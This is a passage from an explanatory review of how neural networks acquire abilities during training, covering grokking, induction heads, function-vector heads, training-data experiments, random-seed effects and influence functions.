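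Nobody built trigonometry into the network, so the researchers tested their description by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the error, while removing every frequency except those five reduced it by 70 per cent.

### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and look for them, using two measures. Restricted loss is the error that remains when they keep only the parts of the output that belong to the trigonometric method, so it shows how well that method would do alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when they remove only the five frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. If excluded loss rises during training, the network has started to rely on trigonometry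 even for sums it had memorised.

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Error on new sums | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high | The trigonometric circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | The memorised solution disappears |

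The circuit therefore formed gradually, and well before the jump. The networks got new sums right only after training had removed the memorised solution. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the learning rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the trigonometric solution because it needs smaller weights than the memorised one. The networks never made the jump without weight decay or some similar pressure.

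This history could be traced only after the finished network had been analysed, because both measures require the five frequencies and nobody knew them until training was over. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares the analysis of finished models to an autopsy, and wants researchers to watch training for early signs of unsafe behaviour so that they can intervene. Restricted loss would have made a poor warning sign for this purpose, because it could be calculated only afterwards. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

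Networks that multiply are harder to read than networks that add, which makes their progress through training harder to measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best measure of progress in addition, based on how few frequencies dominate, was not the best one for multiplication, where networks seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent spread to listing the numbers in their usual order. If they are listed as powers of a suitable number instead, multiplying them means adding exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which leaves 3. In this order the network again has only a few important frequencies, and it multiplies by adding on a clock. Tracking the ordinary frequencies through training would therefore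 have been the wrong way to measure what the network was learning.

Similar circuits appear in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delay and similar periodic features in an image generator that learned to add from pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism even for addition, so measures that suit one network may not suit another.

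### Mrs Dursley and Mrs Potter

In language models, the best-studied case is the induction head. This is an attention head that helps a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs", and treat each word as one token. The circuit works in two steps:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
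2. When the model reaches the later "Mrs", the induction head looks for a token that followed "Mrs" before. It finds "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to come next.

The same circuit works on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a store of memorised phrases. It also supports in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from the text of the prompt, without any change to its weights.

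Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in natural-log units of probability. On a typical text, the probability the model gave the 500th token rose from less than 1.2 times the probability it gave the 50th to about 1.5 times. The change happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appeared in the same period. The change also left a visible bump in the models' overall error curve.

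The models' mistakes changed too. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting "Dursleys" when it came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would make, since both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning with interventions as well as timing. An ordinary one-layer model can't form an induction head, because the circuit needs two layers. They changed the architecture to let a head match on the previous token as well as the current one, so one layer was enough. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

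For large models, the paper's only evidence was the coincidence in timing, measured with as few as 15 checkpoints. The paper notes that the models might have learned something more general at that moment, such as how to combine layers, and that this could have produced induction heads and other mechanisms together.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how long induction heads take to appear. The researchers found a simple structure in the weights of an induction head and derived it for a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these account for the head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. As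 with modular addition, the researchers had to know the finished circuit's structure before they could explain how it formed.

### An ability that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a model that acquires in-context learning may later lose it. Most researchers had assumed that the model would keep it. They trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters and then one more for the network to label. Three of the eight were of the same kind as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. But each kind of character kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

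To find out whether a network was copying or memorising, Singh and colleagues gave it sequences with random labels, where only copying would work. The networks' ability to copy rose to a peak, then gradually disappeared as memorisation took over. Their error on the training task kept falling throughout, so it gave no sign of this loss. Earlier researchers using the same settings missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

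A penalty on large weights seemed to stop networks from losing the ability to copy, at least for as long as they were trained. This fits the modular addition result, where pressure towards small weights also favoured the more general method over the memorised one. The two methods may compete for space inside the network, since wider networks kept the ability to copy for longer. Carroll and colleagues later saw the same kind of switch in their regression puzzles and used the local learning coefficient to help explain it.

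Singh and colleagues measured behaviour and did not identify the circuit that faded, though they suggested it might involve induction heads. They also did not test full language models, which clearly do both kinds of learning at once.

### The heads that replaced them

In-context learning also commonly means working out a task from a few examples. Given ten English words with their French translations, a capable model will translate an eleventh. It can't copy the answer, because the answer isn't in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task itself. Adding that activity to a model's computation can make the model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are useless.

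Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks like these, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but some heads score highly as both types. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads.

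This is consistent with the measurements of Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on sequences of artificial tokens, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. How much a model relies on induction heads depends on the task as well as the model's size. But the broader idea that they account for most of what people call in-context learning in large models no longer holds up.

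By the end of training, function-vector heads matter most for the Pythia models' accuracy on few-example tasks, but someone judging by timing alone would have picked the induction heads. Accuracy starts to rise at about step 1,000 of 143,000, just when induction heads appear, and the function-vector heads don't emerge until about step 16,000.

The checkpoints also showed that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed their function during training, while none changed in the other direction. Studying only the finished models could not have revealed this. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. The heads may instead perform several functions, and their attention may merely look less like induction as they take on more. Suppressing induction heads during training would test whether function-vector heads still develop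 without them, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

### Interfering with development

In 2024, Chen and colleagues followed how models that learn by filling in missing words pick up grammar during training. Early in training, some attention heads in these models suddenly start to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The models' scores on grammar tests improve soon afterwards. This order suggests that the heads help the models learn grammar, but something else might cause both changes.

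Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that could discourage or encourage this pattern of attention at chosen times. When they suppressed the pattern, the models became worse at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is much better evidence of causation than the order of events, and Biderman and colleagues cite the work as showing that the internal structure causes the grammatical ability. Surprisingly, suppressing the pattern briefly and then allowing it to develop produced a better model than not intervening at all, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful things the model could be learning.

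Leavitt and Morcos ran a similar experiment in 2020 on the highly selective neurons that Saphra calls leftovers. These neurons, which are common in image classifiers, respond strongly to one class of image, such as buses, and hardly at all to others. To test whether networks rely on them to recognise those classes, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that made neurons more or less selective. Networks with much less selective neurons classified images about as well as networks trained without the term, and sometimes better. Making neurons more selective reduced accuracy.

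Research on finished networks had correctly shown that selective neurons were of little use, but had not explained why they exist. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that selective neurons appear in the first few passes through the data and then mostly fade. Switching them off in that early period damaged the network. Preventing selectivity from the start also made the final network worse, while suppressing it later had little effect. The selective neurons in a finished network seem to be what remains of an early, simple way of sorting images.

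### Thousands of features at once

All these studies began with a particular circuit or type of neuron. To follow thousands of features without choosing them in advance, researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint. Matching the features across checkpoints would then be difficult, because autoencoders often find different features even when trained on the same network.

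Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder reads the activations from all the chosen checkpoints for the same piece of text and produces a single list of active features. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that shared list, using a separate decoder for each checkpoint:

x̂(t) = W(t)a + b(t)

x̂(t) is the rebuilt activity at checkpoint t, a is the shared list of feature activities, W(t) holds one direction per feature, and b(t) is a constant. The training penalty applies to both the length of these directions and the activity of the features. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, the loss is lowest when its direction there has almost zero length. The length of the direction therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

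Ge and colleagues applied this to one layer each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Some features existed before training, as one would expect from the work on random networks, and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, the directions of most features turned by nearly 90 degrees. Once formed, most features lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

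Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated pattern, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear earlier, at about step 1,000, in models from the same family. Both findings may be right, because a head that can copy any token may well form long before most of the features that use it, each of which becomes active on particular repeated patterns.

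The researchers also asked another language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. This is roughly consistent with the theory of deep linear networks, in which strong, broad patterns are learned first, though a complexity rating does not measure a mode's strength.

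### What the average hides

During training, developers usually watch the average error over many tokens, which can hide almost any individual development. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the error on those tokens suddenly drops by 2. The average falls by only 0.002, which nobody would notice. If hundreds of skills improve like this at different times, the average curve will look smooth. Biderman and colleagues report that in 2026 Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the error by type of example and found sudden improvements in particular skills that didn't show up in the overall curve.

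Comparing a model with simpler predictors can also distinguish stages of learning. Trott describes research by Tyler Chang and others on models with about 124 million parameters. Around training step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled those based only on how common each word is. Later they most resembled predictions based on the one preceding word, then on the preceding two, three and four words.

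Trott also describes a 2025 study by Fehlauer and colleagues that helps show how much of this history would repeat if the model were trained again. The study compared Pythia models that saw the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Their predictions first became much more alike, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, though smaller models converged less at the end. Trott thinks the early agreement may come from simple word statistics that every model learns. The final convergence of the largest models in the study gives some hope that one account of training will cover many models, though their circuits may still differ.

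Much of this research uses Pythia because few large models have public checkpoints. Researchers often sample only some of Pythia's checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt used eight, so their timings of 1,000 and 16,000 steps are approximate. The spacing matters most for sudden changes. In a large model, the transition that Olsson and colleagues saw takes up only 1 or 2 per cent of training. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 7 per cent of training apart, so two abilities that appeared at quite different times could seem to have appeared together.

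## Experiments that change the data, the objective or the learning rule

Saying that part of a training setup caused a property of a network implies that the network would have turned out differently without that part. For the fitted line, anyone can check this by leaving out a point and recalculating the slope. Nobody can do that calculation for a large network, so researchers have to retrain it with one thing changed. Retraining gives stronger evidence than watching a single run, because when an experimenter decides which networks get which data, nothing else should differ systematically between the groups.

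Each condition in these experiments requires a full training run, and usually many, because networks also differ by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) needed up to six hours on one powerful processor to train a small network to add. They trained 200 networks of each size, or up to 50 days of processor time per size. Nobody trains a commercial language model 200 times, so most of these experiments use small networks on artificial tasks. Showing that the same causes are at work in a large model takes a further argument. Researchers can use less computation by starting from a trained model and changing only the last stage of its training, as they do when they study fine-tuning that makes models misaligned.

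### Why networks learn from the prompt

Developers train language models to predict the next token, and in-context learning emerges even though it isn't an explicit training objective. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that certain properties of natural language cause this. Words come in bursts, so a name that appears in a news story will probably appear again a few lines later. Most words are rare, and many have more than one meaning.

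To test this, they gave small transformers the handwritten-character puzzle that Singh and colleagues later used. The network saw eight labelled characters and had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight were of the same kind as the ninth, and another three were all of one other kind, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random, so the correct label was rarely there to copy.

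Chan and colleagues measured two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, randomly labelling one character 0 and the other 1. To test memory, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the last character, which the network had to label, matched none of the eight before it.

The more bursty the training data, the better the networks learned from context and the less they memorised. Raising the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, as did making the examples of each kind look less alike. The latter result surprised the researchers, since less similar examples make the task harder, but apparently the change hindered memorising more than it hindered learning from context. Giving each kind several possible labels, and picking one for each sequence, also improved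 learning from context.

It isn't always clear what a change to the data has altered. With 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, each kind appears a sixteenth as often in training, so the network may have had less chance to memorise the labels. Chan and colleagues adjusted for the number of times each kind had appeared, and the network trained on 1,600 kinds still memorised much more slowly. They also went up to 12,800 kinds by rotating and flipping the characters and counting each version as a new kind. Because some characters look the same when rotated or flipped, this probably also meant that one picture could have two labels, which encourages in-context learning even without an increase in the number of kinds.

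In all these experiments, networks that learned well from context memorised poorly, and the reverse. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities from one network by making a few kinds of character common and most of them rare, according to the formula

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is a character's rank, counting from the commonest, and α sets how uneven the frequencies are. When α is 0, all 12,800 kinds are equally common, and the networks learned only from context. When α is 3, the three commonest kinds make up 97 per cent of the data, and the networks lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 1 they memorised the ten commonest kinds and used the context for unfamiliar ones. By the formula, those ten kinds then make up about 29 per cent of the data, with a long tail of kinds that are too rare to memorise. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same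 formula with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on other training settings.

They also replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. These had the same depth and number of weights, but none beat chance at learning from context, even after the researchers tried many settings. Transformers also failed when the data lacked bursts or had too few kinds of character. In these experiments the ability required both the architecture and the data, so there is no sensible way to say how much of it came from each.

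The experiment shows which properties of the training data are enough to produce in-context learning in small networks trained on images. Natural language has the same properties, so they may well explain in-context learning in language models, but Chan and colleagues didn't vary a language model's training text.

### Sentences that a network only had to repeat

English speakers turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. A rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence gives this result, and so does a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The main-clause rule, which is correct for English, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

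In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on data in which the main-clause rule and the shortcut agree on every question, and tested them on questions where the two disagree. A network that always follows the main-clause rule scores 100 per cent on this test, and one that always takes the shortcut scores 0. The training data could also include statements that the network only had to repeat. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and kept the questions the same.

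In some of the statements, a second clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does, which linguists call centre embedding. In others, the second clause comes at the end, as "that do wait" does. The researchers trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each set of data, and every network answered the familiar sort of question perfectly. None of the 50 networks learned the main-clause rule when the data had no centre-embedded statements, but networks strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded.

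The training questions were the same in each case, so the networks must have carried something over from the sentences they repeated. Qin and colleagues think the reason is that a network can predict the verb from the nearest words when nothing interrupts the sentence, but after an interruption it can do so only if it has kept track of a subject several words back.

The objective also seems to matter. Qin and colleagues cite Ahuja and others, who found in 2024 that networks learned the main-clause rule only when the objective was language modelling, or predicting each next word. That would fit the explanation, because an objective that left out the words of a statement would not reward the network for tracking the statement's subject. The experiments that suppressed grammatical attention patterns and selective neurons also changed the objective.

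A separate experiment varied the number of different sentence structures among 50,000 interrupted statements. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the main-clause rule to structures they had seen but couldn't extend it to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the rule. With between 5 and 20, their accuracy on the test questions often swung up and down during training. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by

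TV = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. A network whose accuracy went 20, 80, 20, 80 would have a TV of 60 points, and one that stayed at 100 would have a TV of 0. Accuracy on the familiar questions was perfect and steady throughout, so it gave no hint of the swings.

Variety in the data determined whether a network learned a general rule at all, but which rule it learned depended on centre embedding. When 99 per cent of the statements were uninterrupted, adding variety to the remaining 1 per cent also made networks learn a general rule, but it was the shortcut rather than the grammatical rule.

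A second task gave a similar result. The networks had to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The correct verb is "smiles", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "smile". When only 5 per cent of the training sentences had centre embedding, most networks did worse than chance on sentences like this one. As the share rose towards half, most learned to match the verb to its subject. Both tasks use an artificial grammar with a 72-entry vocabulary, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models that learn many tasks at once.

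### Five learning rules for one family tree

Neuroscientists have proposed several learning rules for the brain besides gradient descent. In 2020, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, tested how much the choice matters. They used a two-layer linear network and a family tree of eight living things with 15 properties, much like the data in Saxe's earlier theory, and kept both the same while they changed the rule. The weights changed according to

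ΔW₁ ∝ W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ + Hebbian term of strength η

ΔW₂ ∝ (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂

Here x is the item, y its true properties and ŷ the network's guesses. The hidden layer lies between input and output. W₁ holds the weights into it, and W₂ the weights out of it. The number γ sets how strongly the output layer feeds back to the hidden layer. The Hebbian term strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not the guesses are right. Different values of the two numbers give five well-known learning rules, or close variants of them.

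| Rule | γ | η | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Almost 0 | 0 | Reduces the error |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 0 | Compares activity under the network's own guess with activity under the right answer |
| Quasi-predictive coding | −1 | 0 | Lets the output layer suppress the hidden activity it can account for |
| Hebbian | Almost 0 | Above 0 | Also strengthens connections between co-active units |
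| Anti-Hebbian | Almost 0 | Below 0 | Also weakens connections between co-active units |

Networks trained with rules from a large part of this space learned every property. Only those trained with rules in a region around gradient descent also learned broad categories well before fine ones, in distinct stages, with temporary errors like a child's belief that worms have bones. This region included contrastive Hebbian learning and rules with moderate amounts of the other ingredients. Networks trained with full quasi-predictive coding learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time.

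With a strong Hebbian term, the network learned quickly and perfectly, but its hidden layer no longer reflected the family tree. Each item switches on its own input unit, so the inputs don't show that an oak is more like a pine than like a salmon. Only the properties that the network has to predict contain that information. The Hebbian term never uses those properties, so when it dominates, it can't organise the hidden layer by them, though the second layer of weights can still learn every answer.

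Cao and colleagues then taught a network that the oak had a new property and tested whether it generalized the property to other items. They changed only the weights leading to the new property, so the result depended on the network's existing representations. Under gradient descent, the network's predictions came to follow the tree, as in Saxe's earlier theory. With γ at 1 and η at −0.001, the network represented close relatives such as the oak and the pine as opposites, and its predictions about the new property didn't follow the tree even at the end of training.

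The learning rule can therefore change what a network does with a new fact even if it makes no difference to the original task. This supports both kinds of explanation, because the rule is part of the training setup, and it affected how the network handled the new fact through the hidden representations, which a researcher could have inspected beforehand.

The result also depends on the data. Cao and colleagues chose inputs with no structure of their own, and they note that Hebbian learning might well find the tree where similar things also look similar. Linear networks are also a narrow test, so the boundaries of the region can't be assumed to apply to a language model.

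### Seed 93 and seed 205

Chance, a nuisance when comparing two kinds of data, can also be studied directly. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 networks split into a group that got most of these longer sums right and a group that got most of them wrong.

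This may explain some of the reported sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Suppose that 30 per cent of networks succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next. Training one of each gives a 42 per cent chance of a failure followed by a success, which looks like a breakthrough, and a 12 per cent chance that the ability seems to vanish. On a counting task that Zhao and colleagues ran with 250 seeds, seed 93 gave the most abrupt improvement with size and seed 205 gave the steadiest. The difference is due to chance, because the starting weights that a seed gives at one size have no meaningful connection with those it gives at another.

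Some of the change with size is sudden. Single-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were. Once the networks were large enough, training succeeded completely with some random seeds and still failed with others, and the share of successes then grew gradually.

A strict test can also create false jumps, because a 40-digit sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a graded measure, the error on the worst digit of each answer, and the networks still fell into two groups.

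They found the same split in the question-forming task, with 80 seeds. When 90 per cent of the statements were interrupted, three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent, following neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but which rule they followed still varied between seeds. With some seeds, networks learned the shortcut even when every statement was interrupted.

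To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights, replaced the weights near the output with random ones and continued the training. The new data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mix, most of the 80 versions of the half-billion-weight model scored almost nothing because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, some still scored almost nothing, while others scored at least 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give. When MMLU made up more than 20 per cent of the mix, all of them scored at least that much. Training error didn't split in this way, so it alone would not have revealed the difference.

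A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format with every seed at the 10 per cent mix, which is some evidence that chance matters less in large models. But the larger model's runs split into groups in the same way when it was trained on fewer MMLU questions. All the versions of each model also shared most of their starting weights, so fully separate training runs might well differ more.

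These results are a problem for explanations based only on the training setup. When one network learns an English rule and another with the same setup learns a shortcut, the setup can't explain the difference. Adding the seed doesn't help much, because no one could tell from the number 93 which rule a network will follow.

A defender of training can fairly answer that the odds can be explained, since more interrupted statements make the main-clause rule more likely, and a good theory might predict by how much. Biderman and colleagues point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across many seeds already treats what is peculiar to one seed as noise.

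### Reading the rule from the inside

If the training setup gives only the odds, examining the network might show which outcome occurred. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that judged strings of brackets. (Saphra is an author of this paper as well as those led by Qin and Zhao.)

A string of brackets can be judged by two rules. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second, stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that at no point have more closed than opened. In the string `())(`, the number open after each bracket is 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the totals match but the third bracket breaks the nesting rule. Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get a perfect score with either one.

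All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, most either counted brackets or checked nesting. A small third group had learned neither rule properly and judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. These networks can't have used that method on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect the method is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All the networks in this third group had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

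Li and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, with 15 networks for each combination, so the random seed wasn't the only difference between networks. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Weight decay favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others, so it didn't push every network towards the same "simplest" rule. Networks with several layers could learn either rule, partly depending on the seed.

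Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads while the networks processed only familiar strings. Some heads distinguished places where a string broke the nesting rule from places where it didn't. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns improved predictions of which networks would do this, even when the researchers already knew the training settings.

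The role of the heads is less clear. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly and checked how this affected the networks' use of the nesting rule. Networks whose heads always attended to the violations got worse at applying the rule, as expected. Networks with a more common type of head, which switches between violations and non-violations depending on how the string ends, got better. These more common heads therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though their presence was a sign that a network had learned it. Li and colleagues suggest that they are side effects of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

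The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, although the attention patterns had a large effect on unfamiliar strings, sometimes in the wrong direction. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the patterns didn't matter. A part that appears useless on ordinary inputs may therefore still affect what the network does on unusual ones.

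Li and colleagues found a similar predictive pattern in 79 networks that formed questions. Here the predictor was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Disabling those heads had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour on the test questions. They conclude that a good predictor doesn't have to be part of the mechanism, and point out that geneticists can link red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers without suggesting that the hair causes them.

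The researchers could check these predictions only because they had trained hundreds of networks and knew which rules to look for. Someone with a single large model usually has neither advantage. The researchers could look inside a network to see which rule it had probably learned, but they knew what to look for from experiments on training.

### What a match with the brain shows

Neuroscientists can train networks in many different ways, for example by changing the learning rule or the objective, and see which networks come to resemble the brain. They can't do the same experiment on a brain itself. Doerig and colleagues recommend using networks this way, to state hypotheses about the brain precisely enough to test. They want models to explain both what the brain's computations are and how they arise through learning and development.

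A match shows that a training setup is enough to produce the resemblance, but not that the brain uses that setup. Gradient descent reproduces three well-known features of how children learn about living things, but in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, so did contrastive Hebbian learning. The children's behaviour counts against a strong Hebbian rule, at least for data of that kind, but doesn't rule out a range of other rules. The same problem arises for architectures and objectives, because very different networks predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well in the large comparison. Either the differences between those networks matter little to the responses, or the similarity measure is too coarse to detect their effect.

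In the networks that Cao and colleagues trained, strongly negative feedback made the hidden layer emphasise broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, while strongly positive feedback made it emphasise fine ones, such as oak versus pine. If the same holds in brains, recordings of learned representations could help identify the learning rule.

Critics object that the networks are poor models of the brain, because they often behave in ways that people don't. Adversarial attacks, which are small alterations to an image designed to make a network misclassify it, don't fool people in the same way. On a strict view of scientific testing, this difference is enough to reject the networks as models of human vision.

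Doerig and colleagues reply that no prediction follows from one hypothesis alone. The claim that the brain learns to see by reducing a certain error can be tested only alongside assumptions about the architecture, the data and much else. If the prediction fails, the claim or any of the assumptions could be wrong. When planets departed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before giving up the laws. Doerig and colleagues would similarly treat the adversarial attacks as a sign that the networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust.

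This is a good defence of using networks to study the brain, but not of any particular network. If the architecture or the data can always be blamed for a failed prediction, they may also be partly responsible for a successful one, which therefore gives only limited support to a claim about the brain's objective. Doerig and colleagues accept that a research programme has to produce new predictions that turn out to be right, and that scientists should abandon it if they only keep explaining away its failures.

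Predictions about the effects of altered experience would be especially informative. A network trained on a million labelled photographs has had very different experience from any animal, so ordinary comparisons leave it unclear whether a mismatch comes from the data or from the learning rule. In controlled rearing, researchers decide what a newborn animal sees, and they can train a network on the same images. If the animal and the network then learn different things, researchers have to look for the cause in the architecture, the objective or the learning rule, because the images were the same.

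## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to one thing a trained system did. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the system without each example in turn. That is impractical for a language model trained on millions of documents, so researchers estimate what the result would be.

### Removing the 6

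The classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Barez and colleagues derive it by letting one example count slightly more than the others:

1. After training, the network's weights are where the average error is lowest, so the slope of the error there is zero.
2. Let one example count more by a small amount ε. The slope becomes ε × g, where g is the slope of that example's own error.
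3. The weights have to move until the slope is zero again. If the slope changes by H for each unit of movement, they move by −ε × g / H.
4. Multiply this movement by m, which is how steeply the output changes with the weights.

The result is

change in output ≈ −ε × m × g / H

In a network, g and m are lists with one entry per weight. H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and dividing by H means inverting that table.

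The simplest example is a model with one number, an estimate that should be as close as possible to 1, 2 and 6. If the objective is the average squared gap, the best estimate is the mean, 3. For the 6, g is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. H is 2, so the estimate moves by 3ε. Each example has a weight of 1/3 in the average, so removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3. The method therefore predicts that the estimate will fall from 3 to 2, but it actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

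| How much the 6 counts | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 2.897 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Not at all | 2 | 1.5 |

The influence function measures how fast the estimate falls when the weight on the 6 first starts to shrink, and assumes that this rate stays constant. The rate actually rises, because the 1 and the 2 make up more of the total weight as the 6 fades. By the end, the estimate is falling 2.25 times as fast as at the start.

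This error shrinks as the amount of data grows. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, which is 1.5 times for three numbers but 1.00002 times for 50,000. The error grows again when researchers remove many examples at once. If they remove a fifth of the numbers, the true change is 1.25 times the predicted one, whatever n is.

In neural networks, training usually stops before the weights reach the lowest point of the loss, and H often has no usable inverse. Barez and colleagues describe a version of the method that avoids both problems by estimating how the weights would move if one example counted more while the weights, and the network's predictions on its training data, stayed close to what they are now. This change is well defined wherever training stopped, but it isn't the same as the change retraining would produce.

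H is impractically large. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 quintillion entries. A method called EK-FAC replaces it with small tables for each layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these have about two million entries in total instead of a trillion.

### An average run or this run

"How much did this example contribute?" can mean what would happen, on average, if someone changed the data and trained a new model. It can also mean how much the example affected this particular model, given the order of its training data. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two.

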